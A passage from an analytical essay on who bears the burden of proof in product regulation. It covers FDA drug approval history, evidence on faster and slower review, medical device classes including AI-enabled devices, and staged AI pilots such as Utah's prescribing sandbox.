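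The sulfanilamide deaths are strong evidence against relying only on policing drugs after sale, because a recall can't help people who have already died. They are weaker evidence for review by an agency, since a legal duty to test would also have prevented them if the company had obeyed it. They don't help decide whether companies should run trials that take years, because this poison was easy to detect.

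The next disaster happened mostly in Europe. A German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness. When the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, in 1960, the drug was on sale in dozens of countries. Kelsey knew of reports of neurological side effects in long-term users and decided that the applicant had not shown the drug to be safe. Its representatives visited dozens of times but failed to change her mind. In 1961 doctors in Europe began reporting severe birth defects in the children of women who had taken thalidomide. At least 10,000 children were affected.

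Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. A company now had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug, however long that took, and supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. This kind of licensing, in which permission to sell depends on tests the maker must carry out, is called approval regulation.

Thalidomide was an odd reason to pass that law, because the FDA could already refuse a drug as unsafe and had kept this one off the market. Proof that thalidomide helped people sleep would not have revealed what it did to a fetus. But the case did expose a weakness of deemed approval, because the company could have started selling the drug if Kelsey had let the deadline pass. It is also a good reason to put the burden of persuasion on the company. Kelsey was worried about nerve damage and had no evidence of birth defects, so she would have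 lost if she had needed to prove that thalidomide caused them.

### Trials and supplements

The FDA still uses deemed approval for drug trials. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files its plans and may begin after 30 days unless the agency halts the trial. Inaction by the agency is less dangerous here than it was in 1960 because a first trial exposes few people, they have agreed to take part after hearing the risks, and the doctors running it can stop if something goes wrong.

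The 30 days are only a small part of the wait. According to the FDA (2026), some companies have submitted more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and sending only what is necessary can save 6 to 12 months. Companies that fear an objection may prepare for every possible one, so deemed approval can take a long time even if the agency acts quickly. In June 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot in which companies would prepare their applications with research institutions, such as academic medical centres, and file them in parts. The 30-day clock would start when the last part arrived, according to the software company IntuitionLabs.

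Dietary supplements have a permissive default. A company can sell a herbal extract without approval and without showing that it works, and the FDA must show that the product is harmful before removing it. Supplements and drugs have opposite rules partly because a product's legal category depends heavily on what the seller claims, not just on how dangerous the product is. A company can therefore avoid drug trials by saying that its product "supports" health instead of saying that it treats a disease.

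| Rule | If nobody acts | Who must give reasons | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 law | On sale | Government | Punishing a false label |
| 1938 law, new drugs | On sale after a set period | FDA, once the company has filed | Objecting to the drug's safety |
| 1962 law, new drugs | Stays off the market | Company | Claiming that the drug is safe and works |
| Human trials | Begin after 30 days | FDA, once the company has filed | Halting the trial |
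| Supplements | On sale | FDA | Claiming that the product is harmful |

The rule also affects how much people learn about a product. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). A supplement maker has much less reason to pay for a trial, since a bad result could only hurt sales. This fits Hay and Spier's model, which predicts that the side without the burden of production will offer no evidence.

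### The fall in new drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which contain a chemical that nobody had marketed before, separately from other new drugs, such as new combinations of chemicals already on sale.

| Period | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
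|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

The number of new chemical entities fell by about 60%, from an average of 42 a year before the law to 16 afterwards. Peltzman concluded that the law had not reduced the share of drugs that were ineffective, which suggests that it kept out useful drugs as well as useless ones. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and raised prices by $50 million a year by weakening competition. He put the net cost of sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300 million to $400 million a year.

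The hardest step in this argument is inferring the cause of the fall from its timing. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would probably have made doctors and drug makers more cautious under any law. Peltzman's figures give some support to both sides. The number of new chemical entities held steady until 1962 and then dropped at once, as we would expect if the law was responsible. But the number of other new drugs had already fallen by about a third between 1955–58 and 1959–62, before the law could have had much effect.

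Longer trends also suggest other causes. Javorsky reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. The 1962 amendments alone can't easily explain such a long decline, although regulators became more cautious during it. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute. Peltzman had attributed only a doubling of the cost to the law.

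A better test is whether the number of new drugs fell more in the United States than in a country without the American law, so economists have used Britain as a control. But British companies that hoped to sell to Americans also had to meet the FDA's requirements, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

Peltzman's claim about ineffective drugs is also open to doubt. It relies on consumer sovereignty, the idea that what people choose to buy is a good guide to what is worth buying. Reason expected the law's defenders to attack this premise, and they would have a point. Many patients get better without treatment, so neither they nor their doctors can easily tell whether a drug helped, which is largely why controlled trials exist.

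By the mid-1970s critics were also complaining of a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Americans late. US companies increasingly launched new drugs in several foreign countries before trying to sell them at home. A lag is easier to measure than the loss of drugs that were never developed, because researchers can compare when each country allowed the same drug. But the dates alone don't show whether a delay did harm, because a delay can also keep out a dangerous drug such as thalidomide, which Germans could buy in 1960 and Americans could not.

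How much harm a delay does depends on what patients do while they wait. *Peltzman Revisited* finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. It also argues that many people turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, some of them unsafe or useless. If so, keeping a drug off the market doesn't keep patients away from untested products, since some may take supplements that nobody had to test.

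### Faster review and its safety record

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. A drug isn't approved automatically if the agency is late, so the company still carries the burden of persuasion, but reviewers are under pressure to finish. Approval took an average of 24.2 months in 1991 and 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of this drop to the fee laws, or between six and seven months per drug.

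Patients gain from faster review because they get good drugs sooner, and companies gain because they can sell for longer before their patents expire. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that these gains were worth $14 billion to $31 billion. To estimate the loss, they calculated that patients lost at most 55,600 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. At $100,000 to $300,000 per year of life, this comes to between $5.6 billion and $16.6 billion, which Philipson and Sun give as the upper limit on the cost of reduced safety. This seems a generous allowance for harm, because it blames faster review for every one of these deaths.

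The estimate may have been too low, because it relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, and most people who suffer a side effect never report it. For the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues (2005) compared patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers in the records of a Californian health provider, and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks across the country. If 44% of these were fatal, at least 38,720 people died. At 16.2 years of life per death, Vioxx alone took about 627,000 years of life, 11 times the figure for all the withdrawn drugs together.

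Even at the lowest value per year of life, and after discounting, that is a loss of $32 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate of the gain from faster review. An FDA official objected that these were "not real deaths" but the output of a model built on assumptions. A slower review also might not have kept Vioxx off the market. In that case, the deaths are evidence against the FDA's standard of proof or its monitoring after sale, not faster review.

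Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) looked for the effect of haste more directly by comparing drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines with other drugs. They first reported safety problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures while pointing out mistakes in the agency's records. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others later had a severe warning added or left the market, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

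These percentages come to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the threefold difference. A follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more safety problems. Other researchers have challenged the robustness of the original result. Reviewers might also take longest over the drugs that worry them most, in which case risky drugs would tend to reach the deadline even if nobody rushed.

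Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly get around this problem by using dates unrelated to any particular drug. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these periods later had more reported side effects, including deaths. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies didn't seem to time their applications for a December decision.

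Cohen and colleagues think regulators try to finish pending decisions before a break. They think regulators lean toward approval because people judge an agency by how many drugs it approves, while side effects may take years to appear. Javorsky claims the opposite, that regulators avoid risk because they fear the blame for a bad drug. Both could be true of the same agency if it usually decides slowly but hurries before a break.

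Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They don't conclude that review should be slower overall, because they can't observe how many patients the same drugs helped. If regulators are normally too strict, rushing approvals in December could even do more good than harm. But it would be a strange way to correct the problem, since it relaxes the standard only for drugs that happen to be under review at the end of the year.

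### Does approval create confidence?

Defenders of approval regulation argue that it can enlarge the market by giving people confidence in new drugs, so that companies make good drugs they wouldn't make under a permissive default. Suppose a drug that works is worth $100 to a patient and a useless one is worth nothing. If half of new drugs work and patients can't tell which, they should pay no more than $50 for any of them. A company with a good drug that costs $60 per patient to develop and make will stay out of the market. If approval raises the share that work to 90%, patients will pay up to $90, and the company can profit as long as the required trials add less than $30 per patient.

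Javorsky believes that requiring proof helped the drug industry in the United States. Before approval was required, a company that paid for careful tests was at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't. Once every company had to test, trust grew and investment followed. Javorsky points out that the United States accounted for nearly 59% of the value of the world's biotech sector in 2021. But almost every country now has an agency that approves drugs, so the approval requirement alone can't explain why the United States leads.

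The confidence argument is hard to test because the 1962 law applied to every new drug. Researchers can't compare drugs that needed approval with similar drugs that didn't need it and were sold to the same patients. They could check whether sales per new drug rose after 1962, but fewer new drugs also means less competition, which would raise sales per drug even if confidence hadn't changed. Confidence also has other sources. The AI Now Institute notes that doctors can refuse to recommend a drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, so some screening would continue without the FDA.

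Many people buy supplements that no regulator has approved, which contradicts the strongest version of the argument. Supplements are more consistent with a weaker version, in which buyers may trust a cheap product that seems harmless but want proof before taking a powerful drug for a serious illness. The argument should therefore hold best for products that are expensive to develop, dangerous if they fail and hard for buyers to judge.

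### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials to meet the 1962 law's requirement of "substantial evidence." In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory data or results from related drugs, but two trials remained the official norm. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default.

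The statute is the same, but according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, "the burden of justification" has changed. A company used to have to convince the FDA that a second trial was unnecessary, but now the FDA must decide that one is needed before requiring it. The law firm estimates that a second trial typically costs $50 million to $500 million and takes two to four years.

Requiring a second trial prevents some wrongful approvals but causes some wrongful refusals. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach this stage and half of them work. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, and suppose a working drug has a 90% chance of passing. If one trial is required, about 12 useless drugs and 450 good ones get through. If two are required, fewer than one useless drug gets through, but only 405 good ones do. The second trial therefore blocks about 12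 useless drugs and 45 good ones. Even if it were free and took no time, it would be worthwhile only if approving a useless drug did almost four times as much harm as refusing a good one.

This calculation leaves out the confirmatory evidence, which should stop some of the 12. It also assumes that a company can't repeat a failed trial and that trials go wrong only by chance. A badly designed trial can produce the same error every time it is repeated, but a second trial with a different design might catch it.

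Before the announcement, the FDA had often accepted one trial in practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. But a default matters to a company planning its research, because it determines who has to argue for an exception.

The new default may not last. Former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). In June the FDA issued draft guidance on when one trial is enough. The next month RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported that Kyle Diamantas, then leading the agency, was retreating from those policies. Diamantas is now leaving too, and Sara Brenner will take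 over as acting commissioner, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. A company that starts a trial lasting several years because of a policy announced in a journal article is therefore taking a considerable risk. Congress can set a presumption that outlasts an agency's leaders, who could otherwise reverse it without any formal process.

The FDA has also relaxed its demands for diseases so rare that a large trial is impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from February 2026 on therapies designed for individual patients with a known genetic fault. Under this guidance, evidence that the therapy reaches its biological target can support an approval. Jensen's *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026) reports that the agency announced a new framework for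 reviewing these drugs in October, and that one analyst expected it to leave investors with less of a "guessing game". Predictability matters because companies find it much harder to plan for an unknown standard of proof than for a strict one.

### Drugs nobody developed and harms nobody suffered

Peltzman's argument depends on the count of new drugs, but a drop in that count can include both losses and gains for patients. The count falls when a company abandons a good drug because trials are too expensive, and also when it abandons a dangerous one because it expects the FDA to refuse it. Neither drug has any patients to study, so researchers have to estimate the effects of both from the drugs that did reach the market.

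Studies of user fees and deadlines have better data but answer a narrower question. They compare faster and slower decisions by an agency that always requires approval, so they can help it set its deadlines and staffing. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before they go on sale. These studies can't show what would happen if companies could sell drugs without approval, because companies would then submit different drugs and run different trials.

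Even these studies cover only part of the agency's work. Cohen and colleagues had no dates for refusals, so they couldn't check whether rushed reviewers also turn down more good drugs. Averages over a few years are also unreliable when a single product can do as much harm as Vioxx may have done. A study of the same period that happened to miss Vioxx would have made faster review look like a clear success.

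When one country refuses a drug and another allows it, researchers can study patients in the second country to learn some of the benefits or harms the refusal prevented, although the two countries may differ in other ways. The birth defects seen in Europe in 1961, for example, showed Americans the harm Kelsey had prevented by not approving thalidomide.

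## What do medical devices show about lighter and heavier approval?

Since 1962 nearly every new American drug has faced the same burden of proof, so economists have had little to compare it with. The burden varies much more for medical devices. Makers of risky devices must prove more than makers of simple ones, the FDA has moved some devices into less strictly regulated classes, and for years Europe required less evidence than the United States for the riskiest devices.

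### The American routes

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I is for devices kept reasonably safe by general rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing. Most of these are exempt from review, so a company that makes ventilator tubing only has to register its factory before selling.

Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a new device automatically starts in Class III, the strictest class, and the company can't sell it until the agency agrees that it is equivalent. The maker needs approval before selling the device, but only has to prove that it is similar to the predicate. If the benefits chatbot were a device, its vendor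 could win clearance by showing that it sorts claims about as well as an older chatbot, even if nobody had checked whether the older one helped claimants.

The predicate may have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a new device can be many steps away from the last one tested on patients. FDA rules let a company use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled, as Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. According to *From Registry to Reality*, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, called for an end to the 510(k) route because the route could not assure safety and effectiveness.

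A device with low or moderate risk but no predicate can take the De Novo route. NIH's *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023) describes this as a "standalone determination", in which the FDA weighs the device's own probable benefits and risks. Once the FDA grants the request, competitors can use the device as a predicate. The first company therefore pays for evidence that its rivals can rely on, which gives it a reason to look for a predicate, even a distant one.

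Full premarket approval is for Class III devices. The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally through well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones "where appropriate". The FDA may accept other valid evidence, and must consider the least burdensome way to evaluate the device. In practice, even on this route, only a minority of makers have to run randomised, blinded trials.

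| Route | Devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Most of Class I | Nothing before sale |
| 510(k) clearance | Most of Class II | That the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, no predicate | Reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III | The same, normally with clinical investigations |

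*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which dealing with the FDA cost an average of $24 million for 510(k) clearance and $75 million for premarket approval.

Under the statute, implants and life-supporting devices of the kinds on sale before May 1976 are also presumed to belong in Class III unless the FDA determines that Class III isn't necessary. To propose a lower class, the agency must publish its full reasons, the supporting data and the risks. American agencies must also record why an AI use is not high-impact, but they are judging their own systems. The FDA judges products it doesn't sell, and outsiders can comment on its evidence before the decision is final.

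### Faster approval in Europe

For many years, the private notified bodies that approved devices in the European Union certified only that a high-risk device was safe. The FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large trial. Companies therefore tended to launch in Europe first.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 27% of the devices approved first in Europe and 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for device type, company size and other factors, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

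That is a large difference, but the rules may not explain all of it. The figures imply that 103 of the 232 Europe-first devices never received American approval. Companies may have sent only their better products to the FDA, in which case the difference partly reflects the quality of the devices. Alerts and recalls also don't measure the benefits patients lose when a useful device is delayed or rejected. A country that banned all new devices would have no recalls of them, but its patients would be worse off.

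Lighter approval also gives patients earlier access to devices. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, in the same data, American approval came a median of one month after European approval for devices that used the 510(k) route, and 36.3 months after for those that needed a new premarket approval. Some European patients therefore had about three more years with a device in the second group, whether or not it helped them.

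Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh both sides in one calculation. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open, using hospital data from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later than in Europe. But 85% of the FDA-approved stents had a published trial, with an average of 1,313 patients, compared with 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, with an average of 280 patients.

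To find out whether the extra trials were useful, Grennan and Town looked at what European doctors did while American trials were under way. At the start, the stents in those trials were better on average than other stents, but doctors were about equally unsure of both groups. As the trials went on, use of the tested stents increased and became steadier, while use of the others showed neither change. This was most likely because European doctors were learning from the American trials.

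Grennan and Town estimate that the European stent market would shrink significantly without any required testing, which is some of the best evidence that testing creates confidence. The study also counts against Thierer's reliance on learning from use, because European hospitals learned almost nothing about stents that way. Nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

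Grennan and Town then estimated how much testing would bring the most total benefit to patients and companies, after allowing for cost and delay. The optimal trials were at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required, and the American requirement was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum. More testing before sale could have raised the total benefit in Europe by 3 to 7%. If hospitals could have learned as much after approval as from a trial, at no extra cost, the gain would have been 15 to 18%. That is an upper limit, since good records cost money. Still, it suggests that Europe was losing more by failing to learn from patients after approval than by approving stents early.

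Europe also benefited from testing that its own rules didn't require. If American companies had tested only as much as Europe required, the benefit to Europe would have fallen by 6.4%. A country with a light approval rule can do well partly because another country has a heavy one, and it can't expect the same result if every country adopts the light rule.

The best trial length is shorter when trials cost more and longer when existing products are good, because patients then lose less by waiting. Isakov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about drugs for diseases with and without good treatments. Grennan and Town warn that both regions required proof of safety, so stents can't show what would happen without that requirement. They infer quality from what doctors chose to implant, which works only if doctors follow the evidence. Their estimates leave out much of how rules affect what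 companies invent.

### Moving devices to a lighter class

Rogers studied that effect by following device types that the FDA moved to a lighter class between 1980 and 2015 and comparing them with similar types that stayed in the same class. For example, the FDA moved soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II in 1994, after nearly a decade of delay.

For the 12 types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, patents and new submissions rose 140 to 315%. The number of companies entering the American device market for the first time with one of these types rose 600%, from about one per type per decade to seven. Companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions the most. This supports Peltzman's view that approval costs keep products off the market, and the evidence is better than Peltzman's because Rogers could compare these devices with others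 whose rules had not changed.

The effect on safety is less clear. Serious injuries and deaths didn't change consistently after the move to Class II, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggested a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. With only 12 device types, the study could easily miss a real increase.

When devices moved from Class II to Class I, innovation rose modestly, and hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61 to 71% compared with what would otherwise have happened. Prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32% when a language model matched devices to procedures, or by about 13% when professional coders did the matching.

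Rogers attributes the safety gain mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s a company with 510(k) clearance could often use it as a defence in court. When the FDA moved a device to Class I, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't easily escape a judgment through bankruptcy. It did not improve after reclassifications in 2015, when companies had no such defence to lose.

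This fits Shavell's argument about companies that can't pay and supports the worry that approval works badly when it also protects the maker in court. But it doesn't show that lighter approval improves safety in general, because the companies in these cases moved from one kind of pressure to another.

The technology's age matters too. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to a lighter class stops making it less safe once the type is about 30 years old. For moves from Class II, the age is about 63. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines drawn through scattered estimates. But it makes sense that review is worth less after engineers have seen how a product fails and written standards to prevent it.

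### Why the findings point in different directions

Hwang and colleagues studied devices that were new to the market, as did Grennan and Town. Rogers studied established devices that the FDA had already judged to be among the safer types in their class. A test is valuable only if its result could change what someone does, and doctors had much more to learn about a new stent than about ventilator tubing. So it can be right to require heavy approval for the stent and light approval for the tubing.

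The three studies also count different things. Counting alerts and recalls makes light approval look bad because it leaves out the patients who benefited from getting devices early, while counting patents and new companies makes it look good because it includes products that may not help anyone. Only Grennan and Town weigh benefits against harms directly, and only for a single product.

None of them followed a switch from light to heavy rules, which is what many people propose for AI. Europe made such a switch for medical devices when stricter rules became mandatory in May 2021. Gandjour (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, modelled the results for Germany. In the central case, safer devices would prevent 225 to 1,875 deaths a year. Withdrawn products would cause 163 to 1,884 deaths a year, and certification delays would cause a one-time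 total of 700 to 4,200 more.

These ranges are so wide that the new rules could be preventing or causing many deaths. The estimate of lives saved also assumes that the rules prevent 75% of deaths caused by devices, which nobody has measured. Even the number of such deaths is uncertain, since official reports averaged 17 a year while Gandjour estimates the true figure at between 300 and 2,500. The clearest lesson is that when a government tightens approval before it has enough reviewers, it can lose useful products that were already on sale.

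### AI-enabled devices

By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, and 96.2% of them had used the 510(k) route, according to a count by IntuitionLabs. Only 40 had used De Novo. The FDA says the list is incomplete, but earlier counts give almost the same proportion. Most of the devices help radiologists read scans.

AI tools resemble the stents more than the ventilator tubing. The FDA authorised 10 AI-enabled devices in the decade after 1995 and 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Nearly all reach the market through a route that works best for products whose faults are already familiar. A new program may serve the same purpose as its predicate but have been trained on data from different patients, so it can fail on scans that the older one would have read correctly.

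Windecker and colleagues checked the public FDA summaries of 903 AI-enabled devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and stated there was none for 24%. The other 20% didn't mention the subject. Many of the studies tested the software on existing records, and only 12 were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter for age groups, so a hospital often can't tell whether a tool will work for its own patients.

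Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter standard by looking for registered trials, which they found for 34 devices. Most of these trials measured accuracy. Only three measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries and would miss many trials that began after clearance, but even several times as many would be a tiny share of the devices cleared.

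Tools that lack evidence may still be good, but buyers often can't know whether they are. The makers, like those of supplements, have little reason to find out, because a start-up's investors care about clearance and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it helps patients.

### Early recalls

Some of the faults appear soon after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled, some of them several times. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

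Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company. This suggests testing before sale would have caught some of the faults. But devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch quickly. Listed companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault.

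A newer study found a weaker link between recalls and missing evidence. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of this difference disappeared when they adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around each figure was much larger than the gap between them.

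Hardware mattered more, as makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device and only 2.1% of the software-only products. Among recalled devices, the most frequently reported problems concerned how people used them. Running a program on stored scans can't reveal such problems, so requiring only more accuracy tests might prevent fewer recalls than Lee and colleagues' figures suggest.

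Recalls are also a poor measure of the harm AI is most likely to do. A leaking pump is easy to notice. If a program overlooks one tumour in fifty that a radiologist would have seen, each patient's doctor may put the late diagnosis down to bad luck, and nobody will ask for a recall. The low recall rate of software on its own could mean that it is safe or that its mistakes are hard to see.

### Decision-support software outside FDA review

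Some medical software needs no clearance. Under a 2016 law, a program is not a device if it works with ordinary medical information instead of images or signals, makes recommendations to a health professional, and lets that person independently review the basis for those recommendations. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies this test. Under the revision, the FDA also does not enforce its device requirements for some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation, as long as only one option is medically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

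This is a permissive default that relies on the doctor as a safeguard. A dosing program that advises patients directly would still count as a device, while one that advises doctors and shows the basis for its advice might not. The distinction makes sense if doctors have the time and knowledge to check the advice.

Whether a program needs FDA review also doesn't depend very closely on how dangerous it is. A program that measures a harmless feature on a scan needs review, while one that reads a patient's notes and recommends a powerful drug may not. Doctors can check the alerts a program raises, but they can't review what it leaves out. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in many American hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

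### The Swedish mammography trial

A large Swedish trial shows how much more a demanding test can establish. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it, which is the usual method. In the full results, published in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

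A test on old scans couldn't have established this, because it would show which scans the software flags but not whether radiologists act on the flags, ignore them or stop looking carefully themselves. Because the researchers assigned women at random, differences between the women can't easily explain the result. The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

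That last result shows how much approval depends on the outcome a regulator requires. A regulator that required a significant fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings would have to refuse the AI, even after a trial with more than 100,000 women, while one that required better detection without more false alarms would approve it. Proving that AI-supported screening saves lives would take even longer, and some of the extra cancers it finds might never have made anyone ill.

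Judging by the trial's result, AI would have helped screening catch about 67 more of every 1,000 breast cancers among women screened without it. Clinics that waited for the trial therefore found some cancers later than they could have. But nobody knew this beforehand. If radiologists had trusted the AI too much, clinics that adopted it early would have missed cancers instead, and without a comparison group they might not have noticed. The trial also reduced the harm from waiting, because half of the women in it got the AI straight away.

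Regulators couldn't demand a trial of this size for every product. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,059 AI-enabled radiology devices, and testing each on 106,000 people would take more than 110 million participants. Many tools could be tested on far fewer people, because they look for conditions that are more common than breast cancer is at any one screening. A program that looks for broken bones, for example, would find plenty among a few thousand patients. Companies also update their software during long trials, although the FDA can agree to some changes in advance.

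Clearance by likeness could save some of this effort if the first device in the chain had passed a trial like the Swedish one. A later maker would then compare its program with one known to work. The maker would still have to show that its program doesn't make different mistakes, for example by running both programs on the same recent scans from several hospitals and checking the cases where they disagree.

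## Can the burden shift as evidence comes in?

A fixed rule assigns the burden of justification once, usually when people know least about the system, while staged permission widens or narrows with evidence from actual use. The benefits office could let its chatbot sort 100 claims a week while clerks recheck every one. Before starting, it would choose what to measure, such as the share of urgent claims that land in the ordinary queue, and write down at what result it would let the chatbot sort 1,000 claims and at what result it would shut it off. It would also need someone with the power to shut the chatbot off and a motive to do so if it fails. The head of the claims team is a poor choice because they asked for the chatbot.

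This arrangement combines an approval-first rule with a permissive default. The team must justify each step up, but between steps the chatbot keeps running unless someone finds a problem. Developers sometimes do something similar voluntarily when they release a frontier model to a small group first.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

The Utah Code lets companies test AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" its use. A company signs an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates its field. According to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, the company must first convince the state that it has the skill and money to run the product, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that the test is small and short enough to match those risks.

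Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, began the first of these medical pilots in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, set three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians would check renewals before they went out. For the next 1,000, they would check every renewal afterwards, and then they would check 5 to 10% each month. The agreement listed measures but no passing scores, so readers could not tell what result would keep Doctronic in the first phase. One measure was the share of requests the AI approves, which could rise because the AI is competent or because it is careless.

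Nolla Health's pilot, which started in October 2026, goes further because the AI writes first prescriptions. It can prescribe only approved topical acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily. This stage lasts until the 500th patient according to Becker's Hospital Review, or for 500 more patients according to ASCO. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

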